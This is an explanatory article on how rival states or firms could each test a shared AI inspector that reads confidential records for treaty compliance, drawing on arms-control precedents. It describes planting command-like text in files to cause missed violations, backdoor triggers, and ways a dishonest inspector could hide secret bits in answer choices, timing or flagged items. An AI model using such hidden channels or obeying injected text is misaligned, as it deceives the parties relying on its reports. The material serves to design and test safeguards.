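# How Rival Parties Can Each Test a Shared AI Inspector Before Adopting It

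## What the inspector does and why each rival must test it

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads one party's confidential records and tells another party only whether those records show a breach of rules that both accepted. Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a country will not show a rival its warheads and the rival will not trust the country's own description of them. The problem would also arise if two states agreed not to use AI for covert influence campaigns, or if two companies agreed to limits on how they train new models. The evidence of compliance is in computing records, source code and customer data that neither side would hand over. A human inspector could not forget those records after reading them, but the parties can erase an AI inspector once it has finished.

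The host is the party whose records the inspector reads, and the monitoring party is the one that relies on its reports. Before agreeing to be bound by those reports, each party can run an acceptance test, in which it examines the inspector with its own people and methods. Nobody appears to have carried out a full acceptance test on an AI inspector. So far there are a few prototypes, some designs on paper, and long experience with much simpler equipment for measuring warheads.

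### How an inspector works

At its simplest, an inspector is a language model with a fixed instruction and a very short list of permitted answers. A language model is a program whose behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers set by training that nobody can read as rules. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a regulator who wants to know whether a company stores its users' data safely, and a company that does not want its code to leak. The two sides agree on the model, the wording of its instruction, what it may read and what it may output, which here is YES or NO. The model keeps no memory of the job. Unlike a cryptographic protocol, the arrangement comes with no proof that the answer is correct or that the code will stay secret. Both depend on how well the model and its surroundings behave.

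Rowstron (2026) built a fuller version in *Agentic Witnessing*. At the start of a session, the host computes a fingerprint, or hash, of every file it will show. This is a short string calculated from the file that changes completely if one character of the file changes and does not reveal the contents. The host signs the list of fingerprints and gives it to the inspector. If a file is altered later, it will no longer match its fingerprint and the session will stop.

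The inspector runs in a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, and each side compares it with the fingerprint of the program it agreed to. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains that the checking side sends a fresh random number each time, which stops anyone from replaying an old signature. The monitoring party then sends its questions. To answer each one, the inspector can list, search and read the host's files, up to a limit such as 50 requests. It returns True, False, Unsure or Error, and a hard-coded filter blocks every other output, including explanations.

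An inspector limited to four possible answers can still leak secrets. A monitoring party could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then ask about the next bit, and so on. Rowstron therefore caps the number of questions. Each answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits, too few for a 256-bit key. But the cap applies to each session separately, so four sessions could reveal up to 320 bits, enough for the whole key. The cap also limits only the number of bits, not their importance, and a single bit can reveal whether a secret project exists.

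Rowstron tried the system on the code published with 21 computer-science papers. The test emulated the trusted environment and sent the files to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, so it checked the inspector's judgement but hardly tested the sealing. A second AI agent, working for the monitoring party, split each broad question into true-or-false questions and summarised the replies. When Rowstron deliberately paired the code with the wrong paper, the system always answered no when asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether the paper's results came from it. With the right paper, the system gave five answers to those questions other than the expected yes, and these looked correct on inspection.

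Answers to vaguer questions were less consistent. Eighteen answers about whether the code was complete, of production quality or cryptographically sound changed between the two runs on the same code. Many rules in an AI agreement will resemble these questions more than the first two. The test also used ordinary research code, which nobody had written to fool an inspector.

 

An inspector built by Hausenloy and Li works on computing records instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, describes it as a version of Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, with extra software around it. The inspector reads measurements from AI chips, such as power draw, memory use and temperature, and judges whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model was. It returns a verdict, a confidence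 level and the signals behind the verdict. This output is more useful to a human reader than a bare True, but the extra detail can also leak more secret information.

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has also designed a system for running such agents between states that trust neither each other's claims nor each other's chips. Devices on the host's network cables compute fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the monitoring party. Later, the monitoring party picks some fingerprints at random, and the host must produce the original data inside a sealed, guarded room on its own site. Three computers there receive the same data, one trusted by the host, one by the monitoring party and one by a third party. They rerun the computation to confirm that the record is genuine, screen it for banned uses and compare results. Nothing leaves the room unless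 the computers agree, and if they find no problems, the output can be as small as the fingerprints the monitoring party picked.

The design uses an inspector agent at the screening step because deciding whether a conversation amounts to help with fraud takes judgement, unlike checking whether a model is on an approved list, which is a lookup. The design does not rely on trusted execution environments, because their security ultimately depends on trusting a manufacturer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such hardware, also rates it a useful but partial defence and finds the research weak on side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use.

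### Four things to fear

In a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the monitoring party at the other's data centres and the host at its own. Each would therefore have the worries of both roles about the same software.

A missed violation occurs when the inspector reports compliance although the host broke a rule. The host can try to cause one by planting text in its files that reads like a command to ignore errors. The inspector has to read the files, and Rowstron accepts that nothing can keep such text out without spoiling the audit. A signed record of everything the inspector read would expose the trick afterwards, but the detailed log is encrypted with the host's key. A company that suspects a supplier may get a court to order the log opened, whereas a government that suspects another government will usually have no such court.

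A false alarm is a report of a violation where the host broke no rule. It first harms the host, which is accused and may have to open more records to clear itself, and later harms the monitoring party. Commenters on the forum version of the draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, object that frequent false alarms would teach the monitoring party to dismiss anomalies, and that a cheater could then hide among them. This problem gets worse as real violations become rarer. Cankaya grants that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating, a hardware glitch or a misjudgement by the software caused it.

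An inspector can make one of these errors much more often than the other. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model now several generations old, to check solutions to a puzzle in which no two linked points may share a colour. It was right 83% of the time when it approved a solution. But it approved only 14% of the correct solutions, so an inspector with the same error rates would accuse most honest hosts.

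A leak occurs when the inspector's output carries confidential information beyond the agreed report. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency on states' lasting fear of industrial espionage by human inspectors, and notes that host countries inspect the inspectors' equipment on arrival. Isolating an AI inspector does not rule out leaks. Duddu and He point out that a model inside a trusted environment can still reveal sensitive inputs in its answers.

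How much leakage a host can tolerate is unsettled. Rowstron proposes 80 bits per session as a workable cap, while Cankaya warns that even single-digit bits escaping from the sealed room could matter. Information can also leak through channels other than the answers. A device that deliberately gives a wrong result, and so blocks a report, sends one bit. The time an inspector takes to answer can carry information too. Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

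Any of these failures can be caused by a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, known to whoever planted it. Anyone who trains the model or adds material to its training data may be able to plant one, so a Chinese party has an obvious reason to ask whether an inspector built on an American model contains a backdoor, and an American party has the same reason to ask about a Chinese model. A host that knows the trigger can put it in its own files and get a clean report. A monitoring party that knows it can put it in a question, or type it into the host's public chatbot so that it appears in the records. The inspector might then accuse an honest host, or reveal a secret by encoding it in its choices between False and Unsure.

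### Authentication and certification

Arms-control engineers divide these concerns into authentication and certification, using both words in a specialized sense. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines them for equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result. Authentication checks that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it to falsify the result, which gives the monitoring party confidence that the result is true. Certification is the host's own check that the equipment reveals nothing sensitive.

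The arms-control scheme does not fit an AI inspector exactly. In that scheme, authentication serves the monitoring party, but a host that faces false alarms from a language model has just as much reason to care whether the result is true. Tolk also warns that performance testing will not detect a "hidden switch", a feature that lets an adversary make equipment behave correctly in tests and give altered results in use. A backdoor in a model's weights is such a switch. Tolk's remedy for software includes reading the source code, but a model's weights cannot be read that way.

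### Why another party's report will not do

A clean report from the rival is weak evidence that the inspector is sound, because a rival that planted a backdoor would hand over the same report as an honest one that found nothing. Even a rival that planted nothing may discover a way to get violations past the inspector and prefer to keep it secret.

A neutral body has no such motive, and Shumailov and colleagues suggest that one could run the model. They also assume that somebody has already vetted the model for known backdoors. Between rivals, that vetting is the main difficulty. The body's staff may lack the skills of a national intelligence service, or the other side may have recruited one of them. A party that reads the body's report cannot easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a weak one.

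The researcher Carl Shulman said in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that parties can trust that an AI is honest only if they, or people they trust, can verify its honesty. He was speaking of AI forecasters, but the same reasoning applies to an AI inspector. A small state could therefore rely on an ally's laboratory. Arms-control practice also supports independent testing, since Tolk has all parties carry out their own vulnerability assessments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

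Meanwhile, the other side may be looking for ways to fool the inspector. Cankaya notes that an attacker can build a replica of the whole set-up, rehearse attacks on it in secret and use only those that work reliably. If the weights are public, anyone can prepare misleading inputs offline. A party that relies only on an outside report may then be the only one that does not know where the inspector fails.

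A party's own test will not make the inspector trustworthy in any strong sense. Cankaya counts software as untrusted, even after inspection, unless it can be mathematically proven or was made in the relying party's own country, and a shared language model will fail that standard for at least one rival. Three computers that cross-check each other do not help if they all run the same flawed model, since they will agree on the same wrong answer. The draft requires only a sufficient chance of catching a cheat, who must stay hidden every time, and a low rate of false alarms. It is unknown whether inspector agents can meet even this lower standard. Cankaya lists their robustness against inputs made to fool them, their precision and the detection of backdoors as open research questions, and asks whether repeated probing could at least deter a rival from planting a backdoor.

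## How rivals have tested shared monitoring equipment

The closest precedents for testing a shared AI inspector involve simpler equipment, such as radiation detectors for warheads, sealed transmitters for missile silos, and aircraft that carry cameras over a rival's territory. Only the aircraft went through a complete acceptance test between rivals. Britain and Norway, which are allies, tried out a warhead detector in an exercise, and the United States dropped the silo transmitters before using them.

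### Warhead detectors behind an information barrier

A nuclear warhead gives off gamma rays, and a detailed record of their energies can reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a set of hardware, software and procedures that keeps this record from the inspectors and shows them only an agreed result, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) reports that the United States demonstrated such a system at Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 2000. Another American system of about that age, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), splits its electronics into a "red" side, which handles the secret reading, and a "black" side, which receives only the result and communicates with the user.

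Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) designed a detector together, and each country then built one. The detector records gamma energies, and software compares them with those of the declared material. A green light means the material is there, and a red light means it is missing or there is too little of it. The device then deletes its data. Because inspectors see only the light, the two governments considered joint design essential for both to trust the device. They used standard commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and could then check it thoroughly. After a measurement, they could still check every module except the one that had processed the data.

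Both prototypes passed an agreed programme of tests and then worked in an exercise lasting several days in Norway in June 2009. Norway played a nuclear-armed host, Britain played the inspecting country, and a cobalt-60 source stood in for the warhead's core. The host supplied the equipment for the secure area, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the area. The exercise showed that two countries can build a shared detector and run an inspection around it. Because the inspectors did not authenticate the host's equipment, the exercise gave no evidence on whether one country could catch the other tampering.

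Even an honest barrier can leak. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, start from the ideal case, in which the displayed result Y leaves the monitoring party's beliefs about the secret X unchanged:

p(X | Y) = p(X)

This is exactly true only if the secret has no statistical connection with the result, which is rare when both concern the same object. In their simulated example, a genuine item contains caesium plus either cobalt or yttrium, and the host wants to hide which. The barrier shows "Valid" if a radiation count falls within a set range and "Invalid" otherwise. With a wide range, that answer could reveal nearly 0.8 of a possible 1 bit of information about the second ingredient. A narrow range revealed very little and still helped verify the item.

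The 0.8 figure is the worst case across everything the monitoring party might already believe. Suppose its spies have established that the object is either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium. A result of "valid" would then indicate that the object contains cobalt. An AI inspector that answers only True or False can reveal secrets in the same way.

### Who has the last private look

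Authentication and certification conflict over who handles the device last. If the monitoring party has it alone after the host has certified it, the host will worry about a hidden transmitter. If the host has it alone after the monitoring party has authenticated it, the monitoring party will worry about a hidden switch that makes every object pass. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) expect both parties to insist on the last private inspection. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, the engineer Jay Brotz defines the supplier of equipment as whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it in a shop.

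Only one party can be last with any single device, so MacArthur and colleagues propose making several:

1. The two parties develop the system together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host builds up confidence in several copies by certifying all of them in private.
3. The monitoring party picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares.
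4. The monitoring party's own laboratory examines the copies it took home, with any test it likes.
5. Both parties test the chosen copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is therefore the last to inspect, in private, the copy that measures the warhead, while the monitoring party has unlimited access to matching copies. A host that wants to cheat must decide which copies to alter before it knows which ones will go to the laboratory.

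Testing more copies makes it harder for the host to get an altered one into use undetected. Suppose there are ten copies and the laboratory always recognises an altered one. If the monitoring party takes home one copy, the host does best by altering five. The chance that the copy in use is altered and the one in the laboratory is clean is then 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the monitoring party takes home four, the host does best by altering two. The chance that the copy in use is altered and all four in the laboratory are clean is then about 11%, and the laboratory finds an altered copy two times in three.

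Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool available to the monitoring party. Its value depends on what the laboratory can find. The laboratory can trace signals through the circuits, photograph the boards and check whether the installed program matches one rebuilt from its source code. Ordinary trials of the device give much weaker evidence because they miss hidden switches.

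The scheme also depends on both parties guarding the equipment. The host must guard the copies from certification until the inspection, or its certification lapses. The monitoring party must watch the chosen copy from the moment it is selected, while it sits in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues concede that how random selection works in practice is poorly understood, and that it becomes cumbersome and expensive when taken to extremes. They also assume that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

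For step 5, the monitoring party would like to test a warhead detector with a sample the host can't identify, because a host that knows which sample is inside can make the detector give the correct result. But the realistic samples are kilograms of nuclear material that belong to the host and stay in its facility, so MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to see how such a test could work.

Programmable parts make equipment harder to check, since an engineer cannot check software by looking at a circuit board. Benz and Tolk (2018) wrote in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that satisfying both parties at once was still a challenge after some 30 years of research in the field. They suggest letting each party supply the modules it cares about most. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*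 (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) develops a similar idea, building on the two-sided layout of TRIS. The host supplies the red-side hardware, the inspecting party supplies the program that runs on it, and each party brings its own black side to receive the result.

Brotz also proposes a way to test the methods used to examine components. One organisation makes some unaltered versions of a component and some with functions secretly added or removed. A second organisation then examines them without knowing which are which. The results show how often a method accepts an unaltered component and how often it detects an altered one. Rivals could run the same kind of test before relying on a method for finding backdoors in AI models.

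### A message hidden in a signature

Random selection protects against tampering with individual copies, but not against a flaw in the design both sides have agreed on, because every copy has that flaw. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found such a flaw in a scheme for monitoring American missiles.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) retells the story from another account by Simmons. Trucks would travel constantly between the silos, some carrying a missile and some a dummy, so that a surprise attack could not single out the real ones. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was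 present and report the result to the Soviet Union.

The Soviets needed to know that the Americans had not forged the reports, so each unit would contain a Soviet-built module to sign them digitally. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only a holder of the secret key can produce one. The Americans could therefore read each report and confirm that it contained only the agreed facts before passing it on, but they could not forge one.

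The contractor TRW had developed the scheme with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-making and code-breaking service. ScienceBlogs reports that all the experts had approved it before Sandia saw it. Sandia had been asked to help with the hardware, not to check the cryptography, but Simmons noticed almost at once that the signatures could carry a second message.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the trick with the simplest case, in which each report has two valid encrypted forms, A and B, that both decode to "missile present". The Americans would decode whichever one they received and find what they expected. But the Soviet module could send A for a silo in the northern half of the field and B for one in the southern half. Identifying one silo among 1,000 takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but two bits about its location would cut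 the candidates to 250.

Ordinary signature schemes offer this kind of choice. In one by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signer picks a fresh random number r for each signature, and Simmons showed that a hidden message can take its place. An example with tiny numbers shows how. Here "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. The secret key is 3, and the public key is 2³ = 8. To sign the report 7, the signer picks r, calculates x = 2ʳ mod 11, and finds a y for which

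7 = 3x + ry (mod 10)

Picking r = 3 gives the signature x = 8, y = 1. Picking r = 9 gives x = 6, y = 1. The Americans check each signature by calculating 8ˣ · xʸ mod 11 and comparing it with 2⁷ mod 11, which is 7. Both signatures pass. A receiver who knows the secret key can rearrange the equation to r = (7 − 3x)/y (mod 10) and recover 3 from the first signature and 9 from the second. If the Soviet engineers had agreed beforehand that 3 meant north and 9 meant south, they would know which half of the field to aim at.

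Simmons found that, with numbers of realistic size, the hidden channel could carry as much information as the open one. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel is as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. The Americans could have read every report for years without noticing it, because each report was exactly what it should have been. Simmons found the problem by studying the design, after specialists with a direct interest in finding it had missed it.

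The NSA accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. By Simmons's account, the United States eventually dropped the scheme because of its cost. The historical details are shaky, though the mathematics does not depend on them. Simmons recalled them some 20 years later, and a reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that the arms treaty required any cut in Minuteman missiles. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) also traces Simmons's work to treaty monitoring. Because the subject was classified at the time, Simmons presented the problem to other researchers in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who must plan an escape in letters that the warden reads.

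Simmons later described a way for two parties that expect deceit from each other to share a monitoring system. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, he chains signature channels contributed by different parties, so that each needs to trust only its own part and nobody can forge the data alone. No part of the data needs to stay secret from any participant. The scheme assumes that the instruments measure correctly, and that assumption is weakest for an AI inspector's judgement.

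### Certifying aircraft under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty came into force in 2002 and had 34 members in 2018, including the United States and Russia. It let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military activity. A country under observation had to be sure that the cameras were no sharper than agreed. The *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) bars ordinary cameras from distinguishing objects less than 30 centimetres apart, and sets the limit at 50 centimetres for heat sensors and 3 metres for radar. Each type of aircraft must pass a certification before making observation flights, and every member has the right to take part in it.

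Annex D of the *Treaty on Open Skies* sets out the procedure in detail:

| Stage | Limit in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Notice to all members | At least 60 days |
| Descriptions, photographs and operating instructions for each sensor | At least 14 days before the start |
| Whole certification | Seven days |
| Examination on the ground | At most three eight-hour periods, unless the parties agree otherwise |
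| Examination in the air | One, over calibration targets |
| Visiting examiners | At most 40, and four from any one country, unless the parties agree otherwise |

A country that sends four people therefore gets at most 96 person-hours with the aircraft on the ground. In that time its examiners may go anywhere on board. The owner must open compartments and remove panels where necessary, demonstrate the sensors and make every effort to answer questions. The examiners can bring video cameras, audio recorders and hand-held computers, but need permission for other equipment. They must not damage or alter anything. They can keep their notes and recordings, which the owner has no right to review. This is the reverse of the Norwegian exercise. The difference makes sense because members may use only sensors that are commercially available to all of them, so the aircraft should hold few secrets.

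During the flight, the sensors photograph panels of black and white bars of different widths to show how fine a detail they can record. The examiners and the owner study the results together and write a joint report. If they cannot agree on the report's contents, the aircraft stays out of use until they do. Otherwise, it passes. Countries that did not take part cannot reject the conclusions.

Only one aircraft of each type needs certification, but a replacement or additional sensor also needs it before use. A member that later suspects a sensor no longer matches the certified one can demand a demonstration flight.

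In September 2018, Russia presented the Tu-214ON, a new aircraft with a digital camera, for examination under the Open Skies Treaty. The examination was larger and longer than the treaty's standard terms provide for. Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018) reports that more than 70 experts from 23 countries took part between 2 and 11 September. Twenty-two of the countries approved the aircraft, but the United States refused to sign.

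*U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that the American delegation gave no explanation for its refusal. It also notes that the members had already approved the same camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. A Russian official said that the delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington. On 18 September, Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. She did not say what they had discussed or why the government had not consulted them earlier. The United States announced the next day that it would approve the aircraft and signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing. Military Times' *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (2018) quotes a State Department official as saying the review had verified that the aircraft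 and its sensor met every requirement.

The delay cancelled no flights, since a separate dispute had already halted them for the whole of 2018. The treaty required agreement on the report but did not require a country that withheld agreement to name a fault. The United States stated no objection, so Russia could not answer one, and nobody outside the American government can tell whether its experts had a real technical concern or the refusal was a tactic in the wider quarrel over the treaty. Russia later planned to fly the aircraft over the United States. Both countries eventually left the treaty, and according to Janes' *Russia to retrofit and rerole Open Skies aircraft*, Russia decided to refit its two Tu-214ONs for other work.

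### What carries over to an AI inspector

Of these methods, private examination of a duplicate applies best to an AI inspector, and it is easier with software. Copies cost almost nothing, and a cryptographic fingerprint can show that the inspector in use is identical to the one a party examined at home. This largely removes the dispute over who gets the last private look at the model. The dispute remains for the computers that run the model, so choosing randomly among several machines would still be useful.

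Choosing at random among copies of the model would not help, however, because a backdoor planted during training would be in every copy, just as Simmons's channel would have been in every silo unit. The parties would have to find the backdoor by examining the model, and the arms-control methods largely fail at this. Engineers never tested a warhead detector on every possible input either, which Kouzes and Fuller say limited resources rule out. Instead, they accounted for every part and kept the parts few enough to do so, even recommending an old processor over a newer one with unneeded features. A party can confirm that a model's billions of weights are the right ones, but it cannot yet account for what they all do.

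Brotz's standard is that treaty equipment should have the agreed functions and no others. No language model can meet this standard, because a model that can judge whether source code breaks a rule can also write code and follow instructions hidden in a file, among other things, and the parties want it for that general ability. They can apply the standard to the software around the model, which can be short and simple. For example, a host could supply its own output filter, much as each party brings its own black side in the 2024 Sandia design, but the filter could not check whether an answer was true.

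Simmons's discovery also affects how a host should judge an inspector's output. An inspector that returns a written explanation can word the same verdict in thousands of ways, and the choice of wording could carry hidden information. A host that reads the explanation and finds no secrets is therefore in the same position as the Americans reading the silo reports. The host has to remove the choice of wording, which is a good reason to prefer a handful of fixed answers even though an explanation would be more useful.

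Test material is easier to get for an AI inspector than for a warhead detector. The monitoring party cannot bring its own plutonium to test a detector, but it can write as many test files as it likes, hide violations in some, and run them in its own laboratory without telling the host. It is less clear whether invented files resemble a rival's real records closely enough for the tests to be reliable.

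Negotiators could borrow Open Skies' fixed notice period, private notes, recertification after changes and route for later complaints. They should probably also require parties to give reasons for a refusal. The 24 hours on the ground are a poor guide to how long testing an AI inspector would take, because one flight over painted bars can measure a camera's sharpness, but no comparable single measurement exists for an AI inspector's judgement.

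## Fixing the version and the standard for a pass

Before testing starts, the parties must agree on what they are testing, how well it has to perform and who decides what the testers do. Otherwise, a party that dislikes a result could object that the testers had the wrong version, or that the failure they found does not count. The Open Skies Treaty left room for such disputes because it did not define a valid reason for refusing an aircraft.

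### The frozen version

A test result applies only to the version tested. The parties therefore need to freeze the exact model and its surrounding software, and record a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any change. Each party computes the fingerprint from its own copy, on its own computers, and the two compare results.

Testing the bare model is not enough, because Rowstron's inspector can make only a limited number of requests for each question. A model that recognises a certain violation whenever a tester shows it the file may never open that file among 10,000 others. The host also runs the search tool and its index, so it could build an index that never returns the incriminating file. The file fingerprints would not reveal this omission, since they only detect changes to files.

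A fingerprint can also leave out the model. Rowstron's trusted hardware signs a fingerprint of the software that calls the model. In the trial, the model ran on Google's computers, and the host supplied the access key for the outside model it preferred. Google could have replaced the model between sessions without changing the fingerprint. Rowstron also describes running a smaller model inside the sealed hardware so that the fingerprint could also cover the weights, though a smaller model may have weaker judgement.

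A complete frozen version would include at least these parts:

| Part | What the parties fix |
|---|---|
| Weights | The exact numbers, in the compressed format that will run in use |
| Instructions | Every word of the standing instruction and of the rules |
| Tools | The programs that list, search and read files, and the limits on their use |
| Output filter | The permitted answers and the program that blocks all others |
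| Numerical settings | Chip type, software versions, how chips share the work, and how many inputs they process together |
| Choice of words | Whether the model always takes the likeliest next word or draws at random, and how it starts the draw |

The parties should probably fix the questions too. In Rowstron's system, the monitoring party's agent makes up its questions as the audit proceeds, so an acceptance test could cover only a sample of what the agent might ask.

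### Getting the same output twice

Two computers with the same files can still give different answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that one model's fingerprints matched across ten separate set-ups, but only 16 of 20 repetitions on the same input produced identical text.

The cause is rounding. A chip keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model does a vast number of additions for each word. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change, including its verdict.

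Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA chips with ordinary software. The outputs matched to the last bit, even across different chips of the same type, as long as the numerical settings in the table and the format of the weights stayed the same. The exception was software that adds some numbers in whatever order they arrive. Qwen 3 8B, a small Chinese model, varied from run to run with one such program but not with another. One major update to NVIDIA's software shifted a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while a minor update changed nothing.

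*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system built for reproducible output, reports a similar pattern. All outputs matched between two machines with the same type of chip, but none matched between NVIDIA's A100 and its newer H100. Making the output reproducible slowed the model by only about 2%.

The mismatch between chip types is a problem for Cankaya's sealed room, where computers from different suppliers have to agree. One solution is an emulator, a program that imitates another chip's rounding. Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors and exactly reproduced 71 million intermediate values from one block of a small model. It does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which only part of the model processes each word.

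Reproducible output lets the parties settle arguments about a failing case, a specific input on which the inspector misses a violation, raises a false alarm or leaks. When one party reports a failing case, the other can run the input on its own copy and see the same failure, which rules out chance as the explanation. Reproducibility also removes one way to hide messages. If chance could have produced either of two outputs, an inspector built to leak can send a bit through which one it gives, much as Simmons's silo module could. Reproducibility does not make the inspector more accurate. Frozen settings might have made Rowstron's inconsistent answers repeat, but would not have shown which answer was right.

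A commenter on Cankaya's draft objects that any update can break exact reproducibility, so a data centre would have to freeze all its software or keep rechecking it forever. An inspector has much less software to freeze. But freezing it delays security fixes, since each fix creates a new version that needs some retesting.

### What the parties can prove

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, in a form that a computer can check. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. For Rowstron's output filter F, the main property would be that, for every text s the model could produce,

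F(s) ∈ {true, false, unsure, error}

A second proof could show that the inspector never gives more than 40 answers in a session. Together, the two proofs would guarantee Rowstron's 80-bit cap on the answers, even if the model contains a backdoor.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has made them much less work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs finish without crashes or memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes. A filter that compares a text with four permitted words is far simpler than most such libraries.

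Rivals would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small, verified program that rejects any invalid proof. Chinese engineers could therefore use their own checker on a proof written by an American AI.

They would still need to check exactly what it proves. The property given for F does not cover timing, so a filter could satisfy it and still send a hidden bit by delaying an answer for a second. Claude's proofs are also about a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. They do not show that a physical chip behaves like the model, and they do not apply to other types of chip.

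Cryptography can also help show which model produced an output. In one set-up in *Seal, Then Sample*, preparing a proof for a single run took almost 14 hours, and an ordinary processor then checked it in 46 seconds without access to the weights. The proof covered a sample of five of the 163 pieces of the computation. It could give a monitoring party evidence that the host ran the frozen version, but not that the frozen version judged correctly.

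Nobody can yet prove that a model's judgement is sound. To prove that an inspector always recognises help with fraud, someone would have to define such help mathematically, and a party with that definition could write an ordinary program to look for it instead.

The parties can reduce their dependence on the model's judgement by choosing rules that simple programs can check, such as a list of approved models. For the other rules, they can only test that judgement.

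### How many errors to accept

The parties need a numerical limit for each kind of error. The missed-violation rate is the share of real violations that the inspector reports as compliance. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant items that it reports as violations. The limit on leaks is a number of bits per session or per day.

An inspector with low error rates can still perform poorly when violations are rare. Suppose an inspector reads a million items a day, of which 10 break the rules. If it catches 90% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will correctly flag about 9 items a day and wrongly flag about 1,000.

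| | Inspector reports a violation | Inspector reports compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 violations | 9 | 1 |
| 999,990 compliant items | About 1,000 | About 998,990 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Catching every violation would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 110, to about nine in a million. The volume in this example is realistic, since Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of items a day even if it samples sparsely.

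A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true alarms, about 10 false alarms and 8 true ones remain. A second copy of the same model would clear far fewer false alarms.

False alarms also make leaks easier. Cankaya suggests that, in a dispute, the report could consist of the fingerprints of the offending items. A dishonest inspector could then send a message by choosing which items to flag. A choice of 1,000 items out of a million can carry about 11,400 bits, enough for 44 secret keys of 256 bits each, and the flags would look like ordinary false alarms.

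A single yes or no for the whole day would carry one bit. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the answer would be yes every day, even if the host were honest. The rate would have to be about one in ten million for an honest host to get a clean report on nine days out of ten. An inspector with few false alarms can therefore also send much shorter reports.

An average score can hide a serious weakness. An inspector that always catches nine kinds of violation and never catches a tenth will score 90% on an even mixture, and a cheating host will use the tenth. The parties should set a maximum miss rate for each kind of violation and measure each rate separately on files written to fool the inspector, because a low error rate on ordinary files is weak evidence that it can catch deliberate deception.

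They must also decide how to count the answer "Unsure". If it counts as compliance, a host can write confusing files on purpose. If it counts as a violation, honest hosts with messy files will face more accusations. For rules that need judgement, the parties have to agree on the right answers to the test cases before they see the inspector's answers.

### Hiding among the false alarms

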